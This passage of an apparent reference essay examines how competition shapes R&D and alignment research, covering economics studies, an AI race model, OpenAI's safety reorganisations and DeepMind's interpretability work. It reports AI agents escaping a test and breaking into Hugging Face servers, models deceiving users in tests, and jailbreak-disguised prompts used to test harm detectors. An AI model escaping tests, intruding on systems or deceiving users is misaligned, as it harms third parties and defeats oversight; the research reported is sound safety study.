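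The result for patents depends on the controls. Without any, the estimate is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero. Computer makers faced a lot of Chinese competition, but their patenting had been growing rapidly since before 1991, while chemical makers faced little and their patenting had stagnated. Once Autor and colleagues allow for separate trends in these two sectors, the estimate falls to −1.25, and further controls hardly change it. The correction seems justified, since the industries that later faced the most competition were already increasing their patents faster between 1975 and 1991. Universities and government bodies did not patent less in the exposed technologies, so a shortage of new ideas is unlikely to explain the result.

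Total research effort therefore fell, but its share of resources hardly changed at most of these companies, because their sales and employment fell by similar percentages. The data don't separate research from development, so they can't show whether the mix of the two changed.

### Did European companies innovate more?

In *Trade Induced Technical Change* (2015), Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen studied companies in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by ten percentage points over five years, companies in that industry increased their patents by 3.2%. They also spent about 12% more on R&D and bought more computers per worker, but employed 3.6% fewer people. One explanation Bloom and his co-authors discuss is that falling sales of old products free people and equipment for work on new ones.

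They used the end of Europe's textile quotas to test whether competition caused the increase. The quotas ended in two waves, in 2002 and 2005, after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The quotas had covered 77% of cotton fabric products but only 2% of wool ones, probably because of how well each industry had bargained in the 1950s and 1960s. Companies that lost more protection increased their patents faster.

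Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, reanalysed the same data and found a problem with how the study measured patent growth. The study's main method uses logarithms, but zero has no logarithm and many companies had no patents in a given year, so Bloom and colleagues added one to every count. Counts also fell towards zero late in the period because the patent office had not yet decided on many recent applications. Adding one shrinks the measured fall more for companies that started with few patents, and the textile companies that competed with China had few.

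| Average patents per textile company | 2000 | 2005 | Actual fall | Fall after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas had protected the company | 0.72 | 0.042 | 94% | 39% |
| Quotas had not protected it | 1.97 | 0.11 | 94% | 63% |

The companies that lost protection appear to have done better by 24 percentage points, although both groups fell by 94%. Bloom and his co-authors had also run a check with a method that can handle zeros, but Campbell and Mau found three coding errors in it, including that it still added one. The original coefficient was 0.40 and statistically significant. Correcting all three errors changes it to −0.73, also significant, while two partly corrected versions give coefficients close to zero.

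The European increase in patents is therefore not reliable evidence that competition promotes innovation. The criticism does not apply to the results on R&D spending, computers and productivity, so the two continents may still have differed, though by less than the original papers suggest.

### The distance between rivals

Autor and colleagues suggest that a 2005 theory by Philippe Aghion and four other economists could explain such a difference. In the theory, a company's incentive to innovate is the gap between its profits before and after innovating. Competition changes both profits, and its effect on innovation depends on whether the company is level with its rival or behind.

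Suppose a company with a technological lead earns 10 and a company that is behind earns nothing. Two companies with equal technology each earn 8 if competition between them is mild and 2 if it is fierce.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a company level with its rival | 8 | 2 |
| What that company gains by pulling ahead | 2 | 8 |
| What a laggard gains by catching up | 8 | 2 |

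Fiercer competition gives companies whose technology is level with their rivals' a stronger reason to innovate, because innovating lets them escape that competition. It discourages companies that are behind, because they would make little profit even if they caught up.

The inverted U in the paper's title describes the result for a whole economy. When competition is mild, laggards catch up quickly and evenly matched companies rarely pull ahead, so most industries have no clear leader, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, one of the evenly matched companies soon pulls ahead, so most industries have a leader and a laggard, and more competition reduces innovation.

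American industries tend to have larger gaps than European ones between their best and worst companies, so more of them could be on the downward side of the curve. Autor and his co-authors found some support for this within the United States. Patents fell by 2.41% per point of import competition at companies with little capital per worker for their industry, and by only 0.01% at companies with a lot. Patents also fell more at weaker companies when companies were ranked by productivity, profits or debt, but those differences could be due to chance. At companies with little capital or low profits, patents fell by more than company size, so innovation became a smaller share of what these companies did.

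If AI companies have models of similar quality, the theory predicts that more competition will increase their total R&D, while a company that has fallen well behind may reduce it. The theory includes only one kind of innovation, so it makes no prediction about basic research. The import studies also concern a competitor whose advantage was low cost, whereas the leading AI companies compete on technology. Bloom and colleagues found that imports from other developed countries, whose technology was comparable, had no significant effect on innovation in Europe. This result has attracted less attention than their findings on China but may be more relevant to AI.

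### Research that rivals can use

Competition could especially affect basic research because its results are hard to keep from rivals. Patents and secrecy can protect a product, but company scientists usually publish their research. Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory did the research behind the laser printer, which earned Xerox enough to recover its investment in the laboratory. But Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from other discoveries made there.

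Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, measured both effects for 3,807 American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They collected about 800,000 scientific papers by the companies' researchers and looked for patents that cited them. They took a citation from the company's own patent as a sign that it had used the research, and one from another company's patent as a sign of a spillover, which they weighted more heavily if the two companies sold similar products. As a check, they compared patent citations with an earlier survey of laboratory directors and found that companies whose patents cited more science had also reported using more of it.

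Companies published more when their own patents cited their earlier papers, and less when rivals' patents did. A 10% increase in internal citations goes with about 0.7% more papers, and a 10% increase in rival citations with about 0.7% fewer. The figure for rivals probably understates how much spillovers discourage publication, because a promising field attracts both more research and more citations. To reduce this problem, Arora and colleagues used differences in R&D tax credits, which affect how much rivals patent but not how promising the field is. The estimated effect of rival citations then doubles, to about 1.4% fewer papers, though they do not claim that this estimate is causal.

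Only some internal uses seem to protect research. Citations to papers from the previous five years predicted more publishing, as did citations from the company's more valuable patents. Citations to older papers did not, and citations from less valuable patents made no detectable difference. Managers apparently fund research that has recently contributed to something important. Basic alignment research would often not meet this standard, since its uses are distant by definition.

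Conditions have become less favorable to corporate research over time. In 1990, company patents cited their own company's science and rivals' science equally often, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association. Research fell from 31% of American companies' R&D spending in 1985 to about 20% in 2008. In the published version of their study, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) predict that companies will reduce the share of research further as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of it.

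Spillovers probably explain less of the fall in company papers than the 2020 version states. Arora and colleagues calculate that changes in citations could account for up to 40% of it. They seem to have multiplied their estimates by the growth in citations, 350% for rivals and 150% for internal use, which works only for small changes. A 350% increase multiplies rival citations by 4.5, and 4.5 to the power −0.146 is 0.80, so papers would fall by 20% rather than 50%. Internal use adds back about 8%, leaving a net fall of 13%. Papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60%, so spillovers would explain roughly a fifth of the decline.

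This is still the best evidence that rivalry changes the composition of R&D as well as its total, although it is based on papers rather than spending. In these data, a company that stopped publishing but continued its research would look the same as one that closed its laboratory.

### When a rival's use is good for the company

Unlike most industrial research, alignment research may benefit the company that publishes it when a rival uses it to avoid a disaster, because a disaster at one AI company could harm them all, through new laws, lost customers or worse. Xerox, by contrast, loses sales if a rival uses its ideas to build a better computer.

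Suppose a research project costs a company $5 million, earns it $3 million through better products, and costs it $2 million in sales because rivals use the findings to improve their products too. The company would lose $4 million, so it should not fund the project. Now suppose rivals' use of the findings also makes a shared disaster less likely, and that this is worth $6 million to the company. The project is then worth $2 million, so the company has a reason both to do it and to publish it.

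However, the company would do even better if a rival paid for the work, because it would get the $6 million of protection, and perhaps some of the product benefit, for free. Each company may therefore wait for another to do the work, and pressure to finish a product makes waiting more attractive. Spillovers deter companies less when the danger is shared, but each company is still tempted to rely on others.

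Near-term safety work is less exposed to this problem. A fix for a flaw in one company's model mainly benefits that company and its customers, and may be of little use to rivals whose models have different flaws. A general theory of how models come to deceive people would be useful to everyone, so whoever developed it would capture a smaller share of the benefit. Rivalry should therefore favour near-term work, unless companies place a high value on protection from one another's mistakes and can't count on anyone else to provide it.

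Some findings do not fit neatly into either category. An account of how networks store knowledge might help a rival make its model both safer and more capable. The lost sales could then exceed the value of the protection, and the company might continue its basic research but keep the results secret, so the rest of the industry would not benefit.

### Biologists racing for the same protein

Competition can also damage basic research even when nobody has cut it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Several teams often work on the same protein without knowing how far the others have got, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. The field has objective measures of quality, such as how finely the experiment resolved the structure. These measures depend on how carefully the team worked and not on whether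 the protein is interesting.

They first estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite a paper on it, using only facts available beforehand, such as the species the protein came from. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

| | Difference for high-potential proteins |
|---|---|
| Chance that teams were racing for the same structure | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% |
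| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, or 11% |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Important proteins might be harder to work on. Allowing for their size and complexity reduces the difference in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A better test uses publicly funded groups whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They had much less reason to race, since they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers. If difficulty were the cause, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as much on important proteins.

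Their quality also fell, but by less. It fell by about 0.4 standard deviations more among ordinary researchers, which is a more cautious estimate of the effect of competition than 0.7. The same comparison raises the estimated effect on speed to about four months, because the publicly funded groups took slightly longer over important proteins. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields. Those told to imagine more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

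Losing such a race is seldom ruinous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), teams that came second received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. If that penalty is enough to make scientists hurry, a company that expects to lose a whole market has a much stronger reason to hurry.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the experiment from the start. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A flawed study of an AI model may be harder to correct this way, because the company may have released the model by the time anyone repeats the work.

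Important questions attracted more effort from the biologists, who did that work less carefully but did not move from basic to applied research. An AI company under competitive pressure could likewise keep all its interpretability researchers and publish as many papers as before, but check fewer of the results. Answering the three questions about total effort, share and composition would not reveal this.

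### A race model with one kind of safety

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, each company has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest company wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

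A company values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the company does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.6. The follower can win only if its safety is more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, overtaking is therefore worth just under s − 0.3 to the follower, and staying behind is worth 0.4 × s. Overtaking pays when:

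s − 0.3 > 0.4 × s

This is true for any s above 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.5, the safest level at which it still wins. The chance of a disaster is then 50%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If a third company joins only 0.15 behind the leader, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of a disaster rises to 75%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. The next table shows this for e = 1, with each company's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

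| Number of companies | Safety if nobody knows any company's capability, even their own | Average safety if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

A race is more likely to be close when more companies compete, and companies take more risks when they know it is close. Public rankings of AI models might therefore increase risk-taking, though they can also reveal that a leader has time to spare.

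The model is highly simplified. It has one race with one winner, while AI companies release new systems repeatedly and lose customers if a release goes badly. In the model, more safety also always means slower development. But some safety work makes a product better, as training from human feedback did, and a company in a race would have no reason to cut that work.

The model's main limitation for basic alignment research is that it has only one safety variable, so it can predict that competition will reduce safety but not that work will shift from basic to near-term. That variable resembles near-term work more closely, since testing an AI system delays its release, while a separate team can study general questions without delaying a release. Read literally, the model predicts that companies will skimp on tests. No race model, even among those of 2025 and 2026, seems to treat the two kinds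 of safety work as separate choices.

A small extension, made for this reference, shows what such a model would need. It divides s into near-term and basic work, and assumes that both kinds slow the company down and make its system safer to the same extent. It also assumes that customers and regulators will not accept a system with less than 0.2 of near-term work, and that a company does no more of it than they require. The totals come from the middle column of the previous table.

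| Number of companies | Total safety work | Near-term | Basic | Basic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |

Here competition eliminates basic research and leaves near-term work untouched. This result assumes that someone enforces the minimum, and that basic research slows the next release by drawing on the same people and computers. Without enforcement, companies could cut either kind of work. If basic research did not slow the release, companies would cut near-term work down to the minimum and keep their basic research.

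## OpenAI's alignment teams, 2023 to 2026

In a race, basic alignment research is most at risk if it needs the same people and computers as the next release. OpenAI tried to avoid this conflict in July 2023 by setting up a team for long-term alignment work, called Superalignment, and promising it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted ten months. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. Much of the work moved elsewhere in the company, although newspapers have often reported the changes as the end of one safety team after another.

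### What Superalignment was for

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. According to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), they planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use a huge amount of computing power to let it work on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

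The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, shows what kind of research this was. Nobody can yet test how a person would supervise a superhuman system, so the team had a weak model supervise a strong one. A model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, labelled a set of examples, with many mistakes. The team then trained GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 merely copied its supervisor, it would score no better than the weak model. If it used the labels as a hint about what the task was, it could do better than its teacher. The measure of success was:

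share of the gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

The best possible score is what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the best possible score is 80%, the student has recovered 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, of the gap. With an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method did much less well at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

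This was basic alignment research as defined earlier, since it addressed a general question and no release depended on the answer. But it needed OpenAI's largest models and the computers to train them, so it could not be isolated from the rest of the company the way a theorist's work could.

### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to be used over the next four years. News reports often shortened this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which could mean much more. If the company's supply doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, 20% of it would grow from 20 units to 160.

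| Reading of the promise | Team's units in each of the four years | Share of OpenAI's four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread over four years | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.3% |
| 20 units every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.3% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% |

The words "to date" seem to rule out the last reading. Under the middle one, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the team's share of compute fell from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, because the promise protected an amount of compute rather than a share and the company was growing so fast.

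By most accounts OpenAI did not deliver even the amount of computing power it had promised. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research had become harder and harder to do. Later that month the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, from about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. Some of those people may have had grievances, and a figure far below 20% in any one year would not break the promise on its first reading. The refusals are more informative than the percentage because they suggest that computing power was scarce and that managers preferred to use it for something else, which is what the team would have seen if other work was crowding out its research.

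### What ended in May 2024

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within hours of each other. Leike explained his departure by saying that safety had taken second place to new products for years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then closed Superalignment as a separate team. The company said it had folded the team's other researchers into its wider research organisation (Holmes, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*).

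Alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model can get access to it earlier and may be able to change how it is trained, while a separate team may produce papers that nobody uses. But integration also makes it easier to move researchers to other work. A manager who needs a separate team's staff for a launch has to ask for them, and the team's leaders can object. In a mixed group, the manager can reassign someone directly, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about it.

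OpenAI continued to publish some of this work after the closure. In June 2024 it published an interpretability method that broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which people could interpret, and, from its research on scalable oversight, a model that helped people find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. But papers lag behind decisions, as patents do. These two are weak evidence about what happened after the closure because the researchers must have done most of the work before it.

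Other work moved out of the company, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. Leike joined Anthropic, where, as 苗 notes, he leads a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, much the same topics as at OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over its alignment work from Leike, followed him to Anthropic in August 2024.

The only count of staff from this period comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and that about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. His count covers only those who stayed from the original group, so the total may have been higher if OpenAI hired replacements.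 Kokotajlo was also a critic of the company and made his count from outside it.

OpenAI lost another long-term group in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left and his AGI Readiness team closed. The team had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, which is closer to policy than to alignment research. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not say how the company was redeploying the other members.

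### Mission Alignment

The mission alignment team, the next to close, resembled Superalignment mostly in name, although both 苗 and Gizmodo treat it as Superalignment's successor. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, led it. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, describes its purpose in more technical terms, as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistently aligned with human values.

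Platformer's description seems more accurate, since OpenAI had a separate head of alignment, Mia Glaese, who still held that post in July 2026. The team was also hardly a replacement for Superalignment, because it had only seven people and these reports mention no share of computing power set aside for it.

OpenAI dissolved the team in early 2026 and confirmed in February that it had reassigned the members. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company in July. 苗 says that the others went to research and product teams. That could be a small case of people moving from long-term to near-term work, but it depends on what they had been doing and what they did next, and neither is known. The closure is therefore weak evidence on whether OpenAI moved away from basic alignment research, though it often appears in lists of disbanded safety teams.

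### Safety moves under research

The reorganisation of July 2026 involved far more people. Zeff reported in WIRED that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and that all the safety teams would now report to Glaese, whom OpenAI had promoted to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Heidecke's responsibilities had included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. The reorganisation changed who had authority over this work, but no team closed, and nobody has reported that any line of work stopped.

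Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two explanations. He told WIRED in a statement that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He wrote in an internal memo, which Zeff also quotes, that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", with much shorter release cycles, and that this made safety harder to coordinate than ever.

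The memo is probably the best single piece of evidence for the mechanism in this comparison. In it, Chen, a senior manager, attributed a change in how the company organises safety to the speed of its releases. More releases require more near-term safety work. Chen did not mention rivals, but a company without close competitors has few reasons to shorten its release cycles so much. He also did not say that basic research would shrink, and OpenAI could meet a larger demand for near-term work by hiring, as the hypothetical Company A did.

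Having a say in launches earlier could make safety work more effective. A tester who finds a flaw two months before release, rather than two days, can ask for different training instead of just a delay. But this helps work on upcoming models much more than research on how to supervise systems ten years away, because that research has no launch to influence.

OpenAI also had a technical reason to bring safety closer to development, one that would have applied even without competitors. It had released GPT-5.6 that same week and said that the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones.

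### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team assesses whether OpenAI's models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designs ways to contain the risk. This is near-term safety work because the team tests particular models against set thresholds before release.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cyber security, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded Preparedness and said that its research leaders for cyber security, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported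 to Jain. Engadget corrected its article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and apologised after learning that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

According to both accounts, the work continues and different people now lead different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The Next Web thought the important loss was that no single team now had an overall view. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, Jain has that view instead. It would be wrong to count this as a closure, and even a real closure would not have been a cut to basic research. If anything, the dispute suggests that near-term work is not safe either, because a company in a hurry can also reorganise the people who test its models.

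### Who left, and what they worked on

苗 calls Heidecke the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years. Such counts mix people with very different jobs. Leike did alignment research. Brundage and Steven Adler worked on policy. Andrea Vallone, according to TechBriefly (2026), studied how ChatGPT responded to users in mental distress before she joined Anthropic. Two further cases from February 2026 were about products. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* lists a researcher who resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and a safety executive whom OpenAI fired after she opposed AI erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

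Vallone, Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July, all did near-term work. If competition simply pushed people from basic to near-term safety work, they should have stayed. Their departures better fit a different complaint, that safety as a whole has lost influence to products.

The clearest recent case involving long-term research, and the most disputed, is OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke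 into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Balesni believed the three were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, a problem that concerns future models at least as much as current ones. So whatever the reason for his firing, OpenAI was still paying for some work of this kind two years after Superalignment closed. The researchers' letter urged the company to keep its promise on monitoring, so they evidently feared it might not.

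### Evidence that basic research continued

OpenAI's papers from 2025 are better evidence than its organisation charts. Some of them report applied research on current models with an obvious near-term use. For example, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to follow written rules against deceiving its users, and covert misbehaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

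Other papers addressed more general questions. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers studied why a model that learns to give wrong answers in one narrow subject, such as car maintenance, may start to behave badly in others. They found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to something like a villainous character. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. That November another group trained small language models in which almost all the connections between artificial neurons were set to zero. The researchers could then trace the remaining connections and work out how the model got its answers on simple tasks. These models were far less capable than anything OpenAI sells and no release depended on them, which makes this work one of the clearest examples of basic alignment research at an AI company.

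OpenAI also funded alignment work outside the company. In December 2023, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, it offered $10 million in grants for universities, non-profits and individuals to work on aligning superhuman systems. In February 2026, the month it confirmed the end of Mission Alignment, it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a UK AI Security Institute fund for independent research.

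Grants may survive competitive pressure when an internal team does not, because they use money, which OpenAI can raise, rather than the staff and processors that a launch needs. But the sum was less than 0.1% of OpenAI's yearly revenue. A grant can also replace a theorist's salary more easily than it can replace a fifth of a company's computers, and outside researchers seldom have the access to the newest models that Superalignment had.

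These papers suggest that OpenAI continued basic alignment research after Superalignment ended, but they don't show that it does as much as it would have done otherwise. All the examples of basic research above also date from before December 2025, when the pressure on the company seems to have increased sharply.

### Did rivals cause the changes?

Several of the reorganisations happened close to competitive events, as the table shows.

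| Date | Change at OpenAI | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Creates Superalignment | Anthropic releases Claude 2 and Meta releases Llama 2 |
| May 2024 | Closes Superalignment | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, a day before Google presents new Gemini models |
| September 2024 | Creates Mission Alignment | The chief technology officer and two senior researchers resign on the day OpenAI announces the team |
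| By February 2026 | Dissolves Mission Alignment | Two months after the "code red" over ChatGPT |
| July 2026 | Puts safety teams under Glaese | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and prepares to sell shares to the public |
| July–August 2026 | Changes the leadership of Preparedness | The Hugging Face incident, and the same preparations |

Many dates would fall near a rival's launch by chance. If rivals made ten notable releases a year at random times, a randomly chosen month would contain at least one with probability 1 − e^(−10/12), or about 57%. With twenty releases it would be 81%. A match in timing is therefore close to worthless as evidence unless something else connects the two events. The first row also conflicts with the hypothesis, because OpenAI created its most ambitious basic research team in the middle of a race, in the same month as two rival releases.

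The code red is a better test because OpenAI itself declared it. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Dataconomy, summarising a Financial Times report, says OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to the chatbot. It says the company refused or reduced funding requests from researchers who did not work on language models, and that the teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora were short of resources. Chen replied that OpenAI was still committed to long-term foundational research and that combining research with real products speeds up feedback.

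Here competition did change the mix of OpenAI's research and development. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found a similar change at companies with high profit margins, which cut research in 2008 to protect products that were selling well. But the projects known to have suffered at OpenAI were image and video generation and other work outside language models, and these reports do not include alignment among them. Mission Alignment closed within about two months of the code red, and the two may be related, but the team was small and its connection to research was vague. The code red therefore supports the general idea that rivals push a company away from long-term work, but provides little evidence about alignment in particular.

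Besides competition, OpenAI faced internal conflict. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. Sutskever, who ran the team that depended most on the leadership's goodwill for computing power, had voted for the dismissal, though he soon publicly regretted it. His vote could explain the refused requests as well as competition does, although Leike complained of years of neglect, not only the last six months. The two causes may also have worked together. Fortune (2024) connected the May 2024 departures with the cost of building AI and the need to keep investors by producing results ahead of Google.

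Another explanation for 2026 is a change of strategy. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that the departures that summer, including the chief revenue officer's, had more to do with a change of direction than with unhappy staff. One source called them an overdue clearing-out of weak managers. The change of strategy was still tied to competition, since the same article reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, wanted new leaders who could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Preparing to sell shares also gives a company a reason to drop projects that don't pay soon, whether or not a rival has just released something.

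Some of the shift towards studying current models may have had nothing to do with pressure on the lab. In 2023 a researcher who wanted to study deceptive AI had to imagine it or build a toy version. By 2025 OpenAI's own models deceived people in tests, so the most interesting material for a general theory was also the most urgent problem in the product. University researchers would have made some of the same shift.

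Competition probably contributed to what happened in 2024 and to the July 2026 memo. The evidence is the refused requests for processors and Chen's remark about release cycles, since the dates alone would not have shown competition's role in either case.

### Total, share and mix at OpenAI

OpenAI's total effort on long-term safety almost certainly fell in 2024. The company lost both leaders of Superalignment and then Schulman. Going by Kokotajlo's figures, which are flawed, it would have had to replace departing senior people almost one for one to avoid a fall. It is unclear whether long-term effort has risen or fallen since. Near-term safety work has probably grown, because Chen wrote of increasing demands on it, but the reports on the 2026 reorganisations describe reporting lines without giving the number of people on each kind of work.

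The share of OpenAI's staff doing long-term safety work must have fallen further in 2024, since the company was growing rapidly as the group shrank. The accounts of the reorganisations don't show how the share doing safety work of all kinds changed. Superalignment's 20% doesn't show this either, because it was a promise of computing power for one team.

The mix seems to have shifted towards near-term work. OpenAI closed a team created for basic research, and now organises safety around the development and launch of models. The sparse models of November 2025 show that the shift was not complete. OpenAI's own list of projects, with the people and processors assigned to each, would be better evidence than staff memos of how far the shift has gone since the code red.

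The best-documented changes at OpenAI are that managers kept processors for other uses and that senior researchers left, several of them to work on the same questions at a competitor. This differs from how American physicists moved to radar during wartime.

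## Google DeepMind's change of interpretability strategy

Outsiders have to infer what happened to basic alignment research at OpenAI from resignations and reporting lines, but the change at Google DeepMind is much better documented. During 2025, its interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and turned to more practical problems. That December, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues published their reasons at length. Nobody closed the team, so the question is why its researchers chose different work.

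### Splitting a network's activity into features

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Networks store more concepts than they have numbers, so the concepts overlap and a single number rarely stands for just one. Researchers have to separate the concepts before they can recover the model's algorithm.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It converts the list into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the original from the few that are active. Researchers hope that each feature will match an idea people can recognise. In the standard form of the team's method, training minimises:

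loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × number of active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

As an invented example of how this can go wrong, suppose the activity is only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features. "France" adds (1, 0), "food" adds (0, 1) and "question" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text about French cooking produces the activity (3, 4), from three units of "France" and four of "food". But five units of "question" also make (3, 4). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second needs only one feature, so the autoencoder uses it and wrongly represents the text as a question.

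The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he learned little in the first half of that year because the team was improving its reconstruction scores without knowing whether better scores made the tool more useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later suggested that this concern was justified, using artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

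### The test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from the team, reported how they had tested the tool on a practical task. The task was to detect whether a user was asking for help with something harmful, using the internal activity of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

The team deliberately made the task hard by disguising some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into complying, such as telling it to play a character. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 unfamiliar ones, which came from other sources and used other jailbreaks.

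The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds the results. The team built similar probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. It expected these to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a detector restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe did better. Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar prompts, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed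 only about half the gap.

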